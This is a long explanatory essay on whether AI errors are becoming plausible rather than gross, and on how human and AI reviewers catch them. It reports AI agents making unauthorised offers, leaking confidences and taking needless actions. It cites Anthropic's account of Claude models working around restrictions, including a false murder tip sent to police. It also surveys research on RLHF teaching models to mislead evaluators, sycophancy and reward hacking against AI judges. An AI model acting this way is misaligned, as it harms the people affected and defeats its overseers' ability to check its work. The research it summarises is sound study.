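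The researchers call a check technical if the agent could pass it alone with what it had been given, for example by updating a schedule correctly. They call a check organisational if the right action depends on other people, for example on whose approval the agent needs or what it may tell a customer. In one task, the agent runs a television station's schedule, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. On one run, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 rebuilt the schedule correctly and told everyone who needed to know, but it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed to it.

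Across all the models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. They did worst on checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, passing 61.3%. The strongest agents failed 305 runs of the 87 tasks that had both technical and organisational checks. In 79.0% of those failed runs, they passed every technical check, so a manager who looked only at whether the schedule, figures and records were right would have found nothing wrong.

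Some readers may spot an organisational error that looks plausible to others. The sales manager would see at once that nobody had asked about the slot, while a colleague copied into the email would see a polite message with a sensible offer. Some of these errors are very hard to see. In the most common failure on discretion checks, the agent gave a secret away while declining to reveal it. For instance, it might refuse to say why a colleague is absent but hedge in a way that makes the reason clear. The message looks like a proper refusal to a reader who does not know the secret.

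The 79% figure depends heavily on the design of the test. The researchers chose work that was technically easy and made the relationships between people the difficult part. They also kept only tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. Agents given harder calculations would make more technical errors, so the figure can't be applied to office work in general.

#### What AI judges overlooked

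Barres and colleagues also tested whether AI judges noticed these failures. Five of the models in the study each read 446 runs three times, without the list of checks, and answered whether the agent had handled the workday well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. The test did not include human managers, who might do better or worse.

The judges' written reasons help explain the result. When a judge approved a run despite a failed check, its written reason left out the mistake in 47% of cases. In 39% the judge described the action that failed the check and called it right, and in 14% it called the action a problem but let it pass. Judges read the two workdays with unapproved offers to the advertiser 30 times in total and approved them every time. In 19 of those readings, the judge mentioned the offer and defended it.

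In more than half of the misses, therefore, the judge misjudged something it had seen. The main grading supports this, because it showed that models could recognise the errors when they were told what the job required. A cheap open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded the runs using the checks, and its rulings matched the agreed verdict of two human reviewers 97.8% of the time. When this main judge disagreed with the reviewers about a whole run, it was always too lenient, so the true number of failed runs is probably somewhat higher.

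#### Doing too little and doing too much

Better models reduce some of these errors more than others. The three strongest set-ups failed 31.4% of the checks on keeping confidences, compared with 48.2% for the three weakest, a reduction of about a third. They failed 8.3% of all other checks, compared with 28.2% for the weakest three, a reduction of about 70%. The result on keeping confidences rests on only 36 checks, and human reviewers and the main judge agreed least on these.

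Giving the same model more time to reason had a similarly uneven effect, cutting failures to do something required by 30% but failures to hold back from something forbidden by only 10%. Unfinished work is often easy to notice because somebody is waiting for it, but an unauthorised promise to a customer may cause no trouble until the customer relies on it.

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* describes the same tendency in a different test. The company, which sells AI evaluation, ran 711 office workflows with GPT-5.5 and versions of GPT-5.6, and the newer model did worse in every matched comparison. On workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two thirds of the failures were unnecessary actions, such as creating a duplicate record, or wrong values that the agent wrote. Failures to find the right information had almost disappeared. These failures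 are a selected set from one vendor's private test, and they exclude workflows that both models failed. Still, if an agent finds the right customer and then creates a second record for them, few people would notice the error from the agent's closing message.

### Computer code

Programmers have an advantage over most reviewers because computers reject many gross errors automatically. A program with a missing bracket usually won't run, and modern editors underline the mistake as soon as it appears. Code that reaches a human reviewer has generally passed these checks.

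Suppose a model writes a program to print the apixaban dose in discharge letters. The program calculates the day of treatment by subtracting the start date's day of the month from the discharge date's. For a patient who starts on 3 March and leaves on 24 March, it gets 21 and correctly prints 5 mg. For one who starts on 25 March and leaves on 15 April, it gets −10, which is less than seven, so it wrongly prints 10 mg. The code runs, looks tidy and passes any test in which both dates fall in the same month.

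Errors of this type seem to be common, though exact shares are hard to find. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies, in which functional and stability bugs came up most often. These are broadly cases where code does the wrong thing or does not run dependably. The ranking reflects what researchers reported, not how often each bug occurs in everyday use. The two leading categories also include both kinds of error, since a crash is much more visible than a wrong result.

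A small survey that Gao and colleagues describe gives more direct evidence about which errors people notice. Its 34 respondents, all of whom used language models to write code, found most bugs easy to identify, with syntax errors the easiest. They found it hard to diagnose misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions, and forgotten special cases like the change of month. These hard bugs were also the ones most like a human developer's, which counts against the idea that AI errors escape notice because they are unlike human ones. Since respondents could describe only the bugs they had eventually found, the survey probably makes bugs look easier to identify than they are.

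Security holes are also plausible errors, because insecure code usually does what the user asked. In an early study of GitHub's Copilot, cited by Gao and colleagues, about 40% of the code it wrote for security-related tasks was vulnerable. Current models write far better code, so that rate is only of historical interest.

#### "Almost right"

Developers' complaints are consistent with this. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, their most common frustration was AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", which 66% of respondents reported, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The survey also found that 45.2% thought debugging AI-written code took more time, and that 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools while 33% trusted it. Trust had been 43% a year earlier, according to VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax* (2025).

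The 66% is a share of developers, not of errors or answers. A developer who met one almost-right solution in a month could tick the same box as one who met ten a day. The figure also covers only errors that developers noticed, often after spending time on the answer, and leaves out the almost-right answers that they accepted as right. It does show that the mistakes that bothered programmers were mostly near misses with the tools of 2025.

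#### Who wrote the bug?

Counting bugs in finished software would avoid relying on memory, but most code carries no record of whether a person or a model wrote it. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software that guesses this from the code's style. In two collections of bugs that people had labelled, it linked 10.79% and 5.56% of the bugs, respectively, to code that a model had probably written.

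These reassuring numbers depend on the detector, and there is reason to doubt it. In the eight software projects the researchers examined, the share of code it flagged as AI-written fell between 2021 and 2025. Over the same period, language models went from a novelty to a normal tool, and Microsoft estimated that AI wrote 20% to 30% of its code. The eight projects might have been exceptions, but it seems at least as likely that models learned to write more human-looking code, so the detector recognised less and less of it.

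Even with a perfect detector, researchers would need to know the total amount of AI-written code. If models caused 10% of the bugs, their code would be worse than average if they wrote 5% of all code, but much better than average if they wrote 30%.

### Facts and news

False facts from language models are usually plausible, like the misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth* and the fabricated references in medical journals.

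The largest audit of attribution in news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Overall, 45% had at least one significant problem.

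The sourcing figure includes both answers with no source, which any attentive reader can see, and answers that credit a claim to a real news organisation that never made it. To catch the second kind of error, a reader has to open the article and look for the claim, and people use these assistants mainly to avoid opening articles. The audit is more than a year old and the companies have since replaced the models, so the rates may have changed a good deal.

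Recall of isolated facts has clearly improved in one respect, since the best models on Artificial Analysis' test now rarely give a false answer when they lack the right one. Answering questions about the news is harder because each sentence needs both a true claim and the right source, and a model can report an event correctly but credit the wrong newspaper.

### Failures on simple questions

AI systems still make gross errors. Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty questions from their 15 benchmarks and found that leading models of January 2025 still failed some of the very easy questions that remained. In one, a person stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, failed to identify "it" as the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85%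 of the time.

However, a mistake on an easy question can be hard to see. Someone who has just read about the coffee will immediately see that the answer is wrong. But if a model summarises a long medical record and reverses the order of two operations, the summary can still look plausible to a doctor. Even a child could have copied the order correctly, but the doctor would need to compare the summary with the original record to notice the mistake.

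More recent results suggest that plain mistakes have become less common but still occur. On everyday questions like the one about the soup and the stove, GPT-5.2 did better than people but still made mistakes. In CoworkerBench, where the technical work was easy by design, the three strongest set-ups failed 3.9% of the technical checks and the three weakest failed 11.4%. At the 3.9% rate, an agent that faced 20 such checks a day would fail at least one on 55% of days (1 − 0.961²⁰), assuming its failures were independent.

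Consistency is also a problem. Barres and colleagues ran every task three times. The best agent, Astra 6.2, solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% every time, so it had mixed results on about a third of the tasks. A person who has done an everyday task correctly once can usually do it again, so a reviewer who sees an agent succeed may mistakenly check its later attempts less carefully.

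### Actions that nobody reads

Agents can also take actions that are plainly wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

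The action was a gross error, because any competent person would know that an AI system should not invent evidence about a murder. It still went undetected for weeks. An agent may take thousands of small steps and present only the result, so nobody may ever read the absurd step, whereas a reviewer who reads a letter sees the whole product. A police officer who opened the tip would also have had a harder task than Anthropic's staff, because a false tip can look much like a true one.

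Cases like this one are a poor guide to how often agents act so badly. Companies publish the incidents they find, and more alarming incidents are more likely to become news.

### The balance in each type of work

| Type of work | Errors that appear more common now | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday office tasks by the best agents | Plausible | Good for one simulated test, weaker for real offices |
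| Code that already runs | Plausible | Moderate, mostly from developers' reports |
| Factual and news answers | Plausible | Moderate, with few recent audits of attribution |
| Professional documents | Gross among unusable GPT-5 work in 2025, uncertain now | Weak for current models |
| Long design, video and 3D projects | Gross in 2025, with more hidden faults in 2026 | Good for 2025, a few examples since |

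A single ratio combining these rows would depend more on the mix of work than on the models. An animation studio and an accounts department could use the same model, and one could see mostly gross errors while the other saw mostly plausible ones. The direction of change is clearer than the current balance. When researchers have compared weaker models with stronger ones, or the same model with and without a chance to check its own work, easily visible errors have usually declined first.

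## Does training on human approval favour errors people miss?

Easily visible errors may decline first partly because of how developers train their models. After a model has learned to produce text, developers usually adjust it towards answers that people rate highly, and the standard method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters overlook an error, this training does not discourage it and may even encourage it.

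### How raters select errors

In RLHF, a language model writes several answers to the same request, and people rate or compare them. Developers need far more ratings than people can supply, so they train a second program, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

A rater who reads "Take 5,000 tablets a day" will mark the letter down, and training then makes the model less likely to write such lines. But a rater without the drug chart will probably give a letter with the out-of-date apixaban dose the same mark as a correct one, so training will reward the wrong dose as much as the right one.

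Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct, 300 contain a gross error and 100 contain a plausible one. Raters approve all the correct answers but reject 90% of those with gross errors and 30% of those with plausible errors. The approved answers are therefore 600 correct ones, 30 with gross errors and 70 with plausible errors. If the model learns to produce answers in the same proportions as the approved ones, the middle column shows its next 1,000 answers. The last column shows the result of repeating the process.

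| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 857 | 920 |
| Gross errors | 300 | 43 | 5 |
| Plausible errors | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Plausible errors as a share of all errors | 25% | 70% | 94% |
| Share of errors that raters catch | 75% | 48% | 33% |
| Number of errors that raters miss | 100 | 74 | 53 |

The raters are as good at spotting errors at the end of training as at the start, but they catch a much smaller share because the easy ones are gone. The model has still improved a great deal, and raters miss about half as many errors as before. So a rising share of errors that raters miss doesn't mean that the training did harm.

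In the first round, the number of plausible errors stays at 100. This is because raters approve 70% of them, which happens to equal their approval rate for the other 900 answers taken together. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this rule. In their idealised account of training, the chance of each answer changes as follows:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

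Here β sets how strongly training favours high rewards, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential term acts as a weight, like the approval rate in the example. Any trait becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average weight than answers without it.

Plausible errors can therefore become more common if the model is bad enough to begin with. If the model in the example had started with 500 correct answers and 400 gross errors, raters would have approved only 60% of the 900 answers that had no plausible error. Plausible errors would then have risen from 100 to 115 per thousand.

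### When raters prefer the wrong answer

In the example, raters never reject a correct answer. Real raters may prefer some wrong answers to correct ones. Suppose they approve 80% of correct answers and 90% of errors that tell people what they want to hear. The ratio of these errors to correct answers then grows by 12.5% each round and more than triples after ten rounds.

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. A sycophantic answer is hard for that user to catch because it agrees with what they already believe. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in one of Anthropic's data sets were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. According to the same paper, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become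 excessively flattering. That flattery was strong enough to notice, but a milder version might have stayed in use.

Training on human approval can only select from answers that the model already gives some of the time. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model almost always gives the correct answer, whatever the user believes, training has little variation to select from and the effect almost disappears. More accurate models should therefore be somewhat less affected by flawed ratings.

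### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to test directly whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. The word "mislead" in the title does not imply intent. They compared two small models' answers before and after training, on 250 questions for each of two tasks.

In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own test cases. In the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice.

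For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from general ratings of chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

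| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The last column is 100% minus the catch rate. Evaluators caught about 70% of the faulty programs before the training and 52% after it. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated these figures only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training. The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although barely more of them were correct.

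The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the change.

The errors themselves had become less visible, and much of this change was a shift from gross errors to plausible ones. The earlier faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the later ones passed every test the evaluator wrote. The later programs were also harder to read. In one case, the evaluator could easily find the fault in the earlier program, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the later one passed only 26.8%. In the reading task, the earlier model sometimes cited nonsensical evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The later model argued consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing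 evidence.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on a more accurate reward, which they gave only if the answer was right or the program passed every test. On a sample of 160 questions, the models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. So the flaws in the reward, more than the training method, seem to have made the errors convincing.

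### Could the model have learned the right answer?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code for the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before the model received them in training. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage.

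With so little information, the model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not detect whether it had. Training could reliably improve only how convincing the argument sounded. When the critics ran the original code, the trained models gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general ratings, using Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read the full passages, and gave the passages to the reward model too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had barely changed in the original study. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it may not explain all of the original result.

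The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and left out the human evaluations, so nobody has shown how many of the corrected model's errors people would miss.

Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article. They added that many companies without the largest labs' computing power also have to shorten texts.

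This defence has some force, because a reward model without the passage, like a doctor without the drug chart, lacks the information needed to check the answer. But the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and, according to the critics, did not mention the missing text. The reading results are therefore a poor guide to how much RLHF misleads people when developers run it well, but better evidence of what happens when the person or model giving approval cannot see the facts.

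The programming result looks more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The larger limitation is that the reward came from two easy tests meant to imitate human raters, not from actual human ratings.

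### A newer test with an AI judge

No later study seems to have repeated the whole experiment with human evaluators and a current model. The closest recent evidence uses an AI judge instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself, judged whether each solution was correct. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

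Accuracy on new problems first rose to about 73%. It then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This happened sooner with a weaker judge. Adding an AI critic that argued against each solution raised peak accuracy to about 75% and largely prevented the decline.

Accuracy can't fall in the example with 1,000 answers, because raters there approve every correct answer. The fall suggests that this judge came to favour some wrong solutions over right ones, as with the flattering errors. A developer would also struggle to spot such a fall on a task with no answer key, such as summarising a long document, because they would see only the rising approval and couldn't tell when to stop training.

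An AI judge's blind spots may differ from a person's. A human rater who sees the same trick repeatedly may also learn to recognise it, while the judge in this experiment never changed. But the result shows that the problem can arise with a fairly capable model and without the flaws in the reading task.

### From "I don't know" to a wrong answer

Training on approval can also make a model less likely to disclose that it lacks information. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied small Llama models that recommended products to shoppers, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The shopper could see only the price and had to ask about everything else. When the assistant had no information about the feature the shopper wanted, Llama-3-8b's answers described the feature as unknown in 62.3% of cases before the training and 9.7% afterwards. The share of answers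 claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

The researchers estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to different answers, and found that its statements to shoppers now depended much less on those beliefs. Confusion about the products therefore could not fully explain its errors. A shopper cannot see such an error in the reply and may discover it only when the product arrives, too late to affect a rating given during the conversation.

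In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, from addition to science questions. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger models further trained to follow instructions were right more often. They also avoided far fewer questions, often giving wrong answers that looked sensible instead. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions.

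"Avoidant" answers include text that does not answer the question at all, as well as polite refusals. The early models often produced such text, and anyone would have noticed it. For those questions, the change replaced a gross failure with a plausible one.

In a second part of the study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct, and they often accepted wrong ones. Easy additions and many of the anagrams were the only questions on which the models rarely made errors and people rarely missed them. An anagram is hard to solve but easy to check, because the reader only has to compare the letters. People could tell which questions were difficult, but they did not reject answers to those questions more often.

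Most of the participants were not experts, so specialists might do better. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. A few newer models rarely guess, at least on Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall.

The study is weaker evidence about human approval than it may seem, because something other than raters' approval must explain part of the change. Zhou and colleagues report the same pattern in the BLOOMz family, the instruction-trained version of BLOOM, which its developers trained on a range of tasks without human ratings. Wrong answers also became more common with size among the models without any such extra training.

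### Guessing without deceived raters

Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive for models to guess on tests, which exists even if human raters make no mistakes. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. In the version of their paper that *Nature* published in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they write that confident, plausible falsehoods persist even in state-of-the-art models.

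Kalai and colleagues begin their account before developers collect any ratings. A model first learns from a huge body of text, and it will make some errors even if all of that text is true. Famous people's birthdays appear many times, but others appear only once, and the model can't work out a birthday from other facts about the person. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues would expect the model at this stage to give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. These errors are already plausible, because the model has learned what a birthday looks like.

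Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance favour guessing, and only a plausible guess has any chance of being right. This would explain why BLOOMz and the larger base models gave more wrong answers even though they weren't trained on human ratings.

The main result of Wen and colleagues is that evaluators accepted more of the models' wrong answers after training on human approval. The incentive to guess does not explain this, because the models had to choose an answer both before and after the training and could never say "I don't know". That incentive can explain why a model answers when it should not, but approval from someone who can't check the facts better explains why its wrong answers become more convincing.

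The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models how confident they should be before answering a test question, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it does better to abstain. One that is 95% sure would average half a point, so it should answer.

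This would reduce confident guesses but wouldn't help with an error the model rates as almost certainly right. Human ratings could also work against it. Zhou and colleagues note that developers' further training has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain.

### Training against automatic checks

Developers can avoid relying on raters where a computer can check the result. They can run tests on a program, compare a calculation with the known answer, or have software verify each step of a proof. If such a check rejected 95% of each kind of error in the original 1,000 answers, 600 correct answers, 15 gross errors and 5 plausible ones would remain. The model would learn to be right 97% of the time, and plausible errors would still be 25% of its errors.

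In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training against the known answers reached a peak accuracy of about 77%, higher than the judge achieved with or without the critic. Wen and colleagues' more accurate reward had a similar advantage over their flawed rewards.

An incomplete automatic check also misses some errors, however. In the programming task, training against the two easy automatic tests produced programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The apixaban program that fails when treatment runs into a new month could likewise earn full marks on simple tests. Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem also rewards a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning.

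Software cannot fully check many kinds of document. It could compare the dose in a discharge letter with the drug chart, but testing whether the letter omits a warning the patient needs is much harder. Developers still depend on human or AI judgment for this kind of work, and many of the errors in it are plausible ones.

### Which claims survive?

The easiest claim to defend is that training on human approval tends to raise the share of remaining errors that are plausible. This follows almost by arithmetic if raters catch gross errors more often than plausible ones and nothing else in the training offsets the difference. The share can rise even if the model improves greatly.

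There is less support for the claim that training on approval makes models produce more plausible errors than they otherwise would. Shapira and colleagues show when this should happen, and the experiments with shopping assistants, programs and AI judges suggest that it can. But these experiments used small models, substitutes for human raters, or both, so they don't show how large the effect is in current systems, which developers train with a mixture of ratings, automatic checks and other methods.

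Plausible errors arise before any human rates an answer, and tests that reward guessing help preserve them, so the evidence does not support the claim that deceived raters are their main cause in current AI. Human feedback can also remove plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions, which many readers would accept but an informed rater would reject.

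What raters know and can look up may therefore matter more than whether developers use human approval at all. Raters who have the drug chart and time to read it can penalise the wrong apixaban dose in a discharge letter as reliably as the 5,000 tablets. Ratings from patients who have just received a clear, friendly letter would do little to correct the dose.

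## Does review catch mostly the errors that matter least?

A doctor who strikes out "Take 5,000 tablets a day" but overlooks a wrong apixaban dose has removed only the error that a pharmacist would have stopped anyway. If this is typical, human review mostly removes the errors that matter least, and a long list of corrections doesn't show that the review did much good. Testing this claim requires assessing how much harm each error could do, as well as counting the errors.

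### Adding up the harm

The harm left in a batch of AI drafts after review is a sum over the kinds of error in it:

harm after review = sum of [number of errors × harm if missed × (1 − catch rate)]

Suppose a batch contains 40 gross errors and 60 plausible ones, and reviewers catch about a third of the plausible ones. These numbers are invented, but the catch rate for plausible errors is close to that in Biro's trial, where doctors corrected a third of the faulty drafts.

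| | Gross errors | Plausible errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 35% | 59% |
| Caught | 38 | 21 | 59 |
| Surviving | 2 | 39 | 41 |

Nearly two thirds of the errors that reviewers catch are gross, and all but two of the errors they miss are plausible. These counts don't measure harm. If every error would do 10 units of harm, review cuts the total from 1,000 to 410, removing 59% of both the errors and the harm.

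The next table keeps the harm of a plausible error at 10 units and varies the harm of a gross one.

| Harm per gross error | Total before review | Total after review | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 680 | 394 | 42% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 410 | 59% |
| 50 | 2,600 | 490 | 81% |

The share of harm that review removes is an average of the two catch rates, weighted by the total harm each kind of error would do, so it must lie between 35% and 95%. Because reviewers catch a larger share of gross errors than of plausible ones, review removes a smaller share of the harm than of the errors whenever gross errors are less harmful on average.

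Even then, review may be worth having. If each gross error does only 2 units of harm, the 38 that reviewers catch would have done 76 units in total, while the 21 plausible errors they catch would have done 210. The plausible errors make up little more than a third of the corrections but account for almost three quarters of the benefit. A manager who looked through the corrections would see mostly trivial ones and might conclude that the review was a waste of time, although it had removed 42% of the harm.

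Averages can also mislead. Suppose that 59 of the 60 plausible errors would do 1 unit of harm each and the last would do 541. The average is still 10, and the formula still gives 390 units of harm after review, but no actual batch would come out near 390. About 38 units would remain if the reviewer caught the big error, and about 579 if not. A hospital could review letters for months with good results and learn very little about whether its reviewers would catch the most harmful error.

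### Who could stop the error later?

Missing the "5,000 tablets" error would do very little harm because someone would almost certainly catch it later. The wrong apixaban dose is less likely to be caught, since a family doctor may well copy "10 mg twice a day" into the next prescription.

We have some reason to expect gross errors to matter less on average, because whatever makes an error easy for the reviewer to see usually makes it easy for the next reader to see too. Suppose an error of either kind would do 10 units of damage if someone acted on it. Suppose also that a second person, with the same catch rates as the reviewer, reads each draft before anyone acts on it. A gross error that the reviewer misses then has a 5% chance of getting past the second reader, so its expected harm if missed is 0.5 units. A plausible error has a 65% chance, so its expected harm if missed is 6.5 units.

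The second reader alone would let through 410 units of harm, and adding the reviewer cuts this to about 255, a 38% reduction. That is not much more than the reviewer's 35% catch rate for plausible errors, because the second reader would have caught nearly all the gross ones. When several careful readers check the work after the reviewer, the reviewer's skill at catching gross errors adds almost nothing.

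This calculation assumes that the two readers miss errors independently. But the errors the first reader misses are probably harder to spot, so the second is likely to miss more of them than usual. The second reader may also be less careful because someone has already checked the draft. A later reader with different information is more valuable. A pharmacist who can see when the patient started apixaban is much more likely to stop the wrong dose than a second doctor who has only the letter.

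#### Output that acts at once

Some AI output takes effect before anyone but the reviewer has read it. An agent that can send emails, pay invoices or delete files may do so as soon as the reviewer approves. The reviewer is then the only safeguard against a gross error, which a later reader might otherwise have caught before it did harm.

The harm an obvious error does can depend on where it appears. Suppose a furniture shop uses a language model to update its prices, and the model lists a £900 sofa at £9. The next person to read a printed draft of the catalogue would see the mistake and correct it. If the price is on a live website, the next readers are customers, who can see the mistake just as easily but have good reason to order the sofa before the shop notices.

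An error can also do harm because people notice it. Nobody would have treated a patient differently because of the rat figure in the *Frontiers* article, but it embarrassed the authors and the journal. An email that addresses a widow as her late husband hurts her as soon as she reads it. Later readers can't prevent this kind of harm by catching the error, and a gross error is worse than a plausible one because more people notice it. A law firm may reasonably care a great deal about gross errors even if no court would rely on them.

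The same reviewer with the same catch rates could remove mostly trivial errors from one kind of document and mostly serious ones from another. We would need records of actual reviews to tell whether reviewers mostly catch the errors that matter least in ordinary work.

### What code reviewers find

Software companies have kept such records for decades, because programmers commonly read each other's changes before adding them to a product. At first sight, the records strongly support the claim. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 problems from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% of the problems did not affect the program's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand or change, for instance because a section was too long, duplicated another or had a confusing name. Mäntylä and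 Lassenius call these "evolvability" defects, as opposed to functional ones.

Other studies found much the same. Siy and Votta classed 60% of the findings from 130 inspection sessions as evolvability defects, 18% as functional defects and 22% as false alarms, according to Mäntylä and Lassenius. O'Neill reported that 85% of the defects found in more than 3,000 inspections did not affect execution, although published descriptions of the methods are vague. Beller and colleagues (2014) later found about the same three-to-one ratio of evolvability to functional defects among the problems that reviewers fixed in open-source software.

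#### A share of findings is not a catch rate

These percentages cover only the problems reviewers found, while testing the claim requires comparing those with the problems they missed. Suppose a company's reviewers find 150 evolvability problems and 50 functional ones, so 75% of the findings are about evolvability. The table shows three situations that would each produce this record.

| Evolvability problems in the code | Functional problems in the code | Catch rate, evolvability | Catch rate, functional |
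|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 75% | 10% |
| 300 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 900 | 60 | 17% | 83% |

Someone with only the review record could not tell these companies apart. In the top row, reviewers miss nine tenths of the problems that could make the program fail. In the bottom row, they catch most of those problems, and evolvability findings dominate the record only because so much of the code was untidy.

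The bottom row is realistic. Programmers usually run their code before they ask a colleague to read it, which removes many functional problems but no confusing names. Reviewers would then find few functional problems even if they were very good at spotting them. But reviewers may also find few because functional problems are harder to spot. A reader can see an overlong section at a glance, but has to work through the logic to discover that a program fails when treatment runs into a new month.

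Mäntylä and Lassenius also cite a true catch rate from Boehm and Basili, who reported that reviews catch 60% of the defects in a product. That figure counts all defects together, so a team could reach it by catching every trivial defect and few serious ones.

#### Does untidy code matter?

The records would support the claim only if evolvability problems did little harm, and several experiments suggest otherwise. Bandi and colleagues compared two systems that did the same job but differed in how well their code was organised. Adding a feature to the less organised system took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. Rombach found increases of similar size.

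This damage builds up slowly, and its extent depends on whether people keep developing the program. Making code clear is worth the time if a bank will extend it for 20 years, but not if a researcher will run it once and delete it. A reviewer who spends an hour on variable names in the researcher's script has caught the errors that matter least. Mäntylä and Lassenius make the same point about software that nobody will develop further.

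The studies also defined defects broadly. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted anything that the review team agreed fell short of good quality. Many of these findings are improvements to code that already works, which are more like fixing a clumsy sentence in a discharge letter than correcting a wrong dose. We therefore can't assume that the 75% applies to other kinds of AI drafts.

### Are serious problems harder to find?

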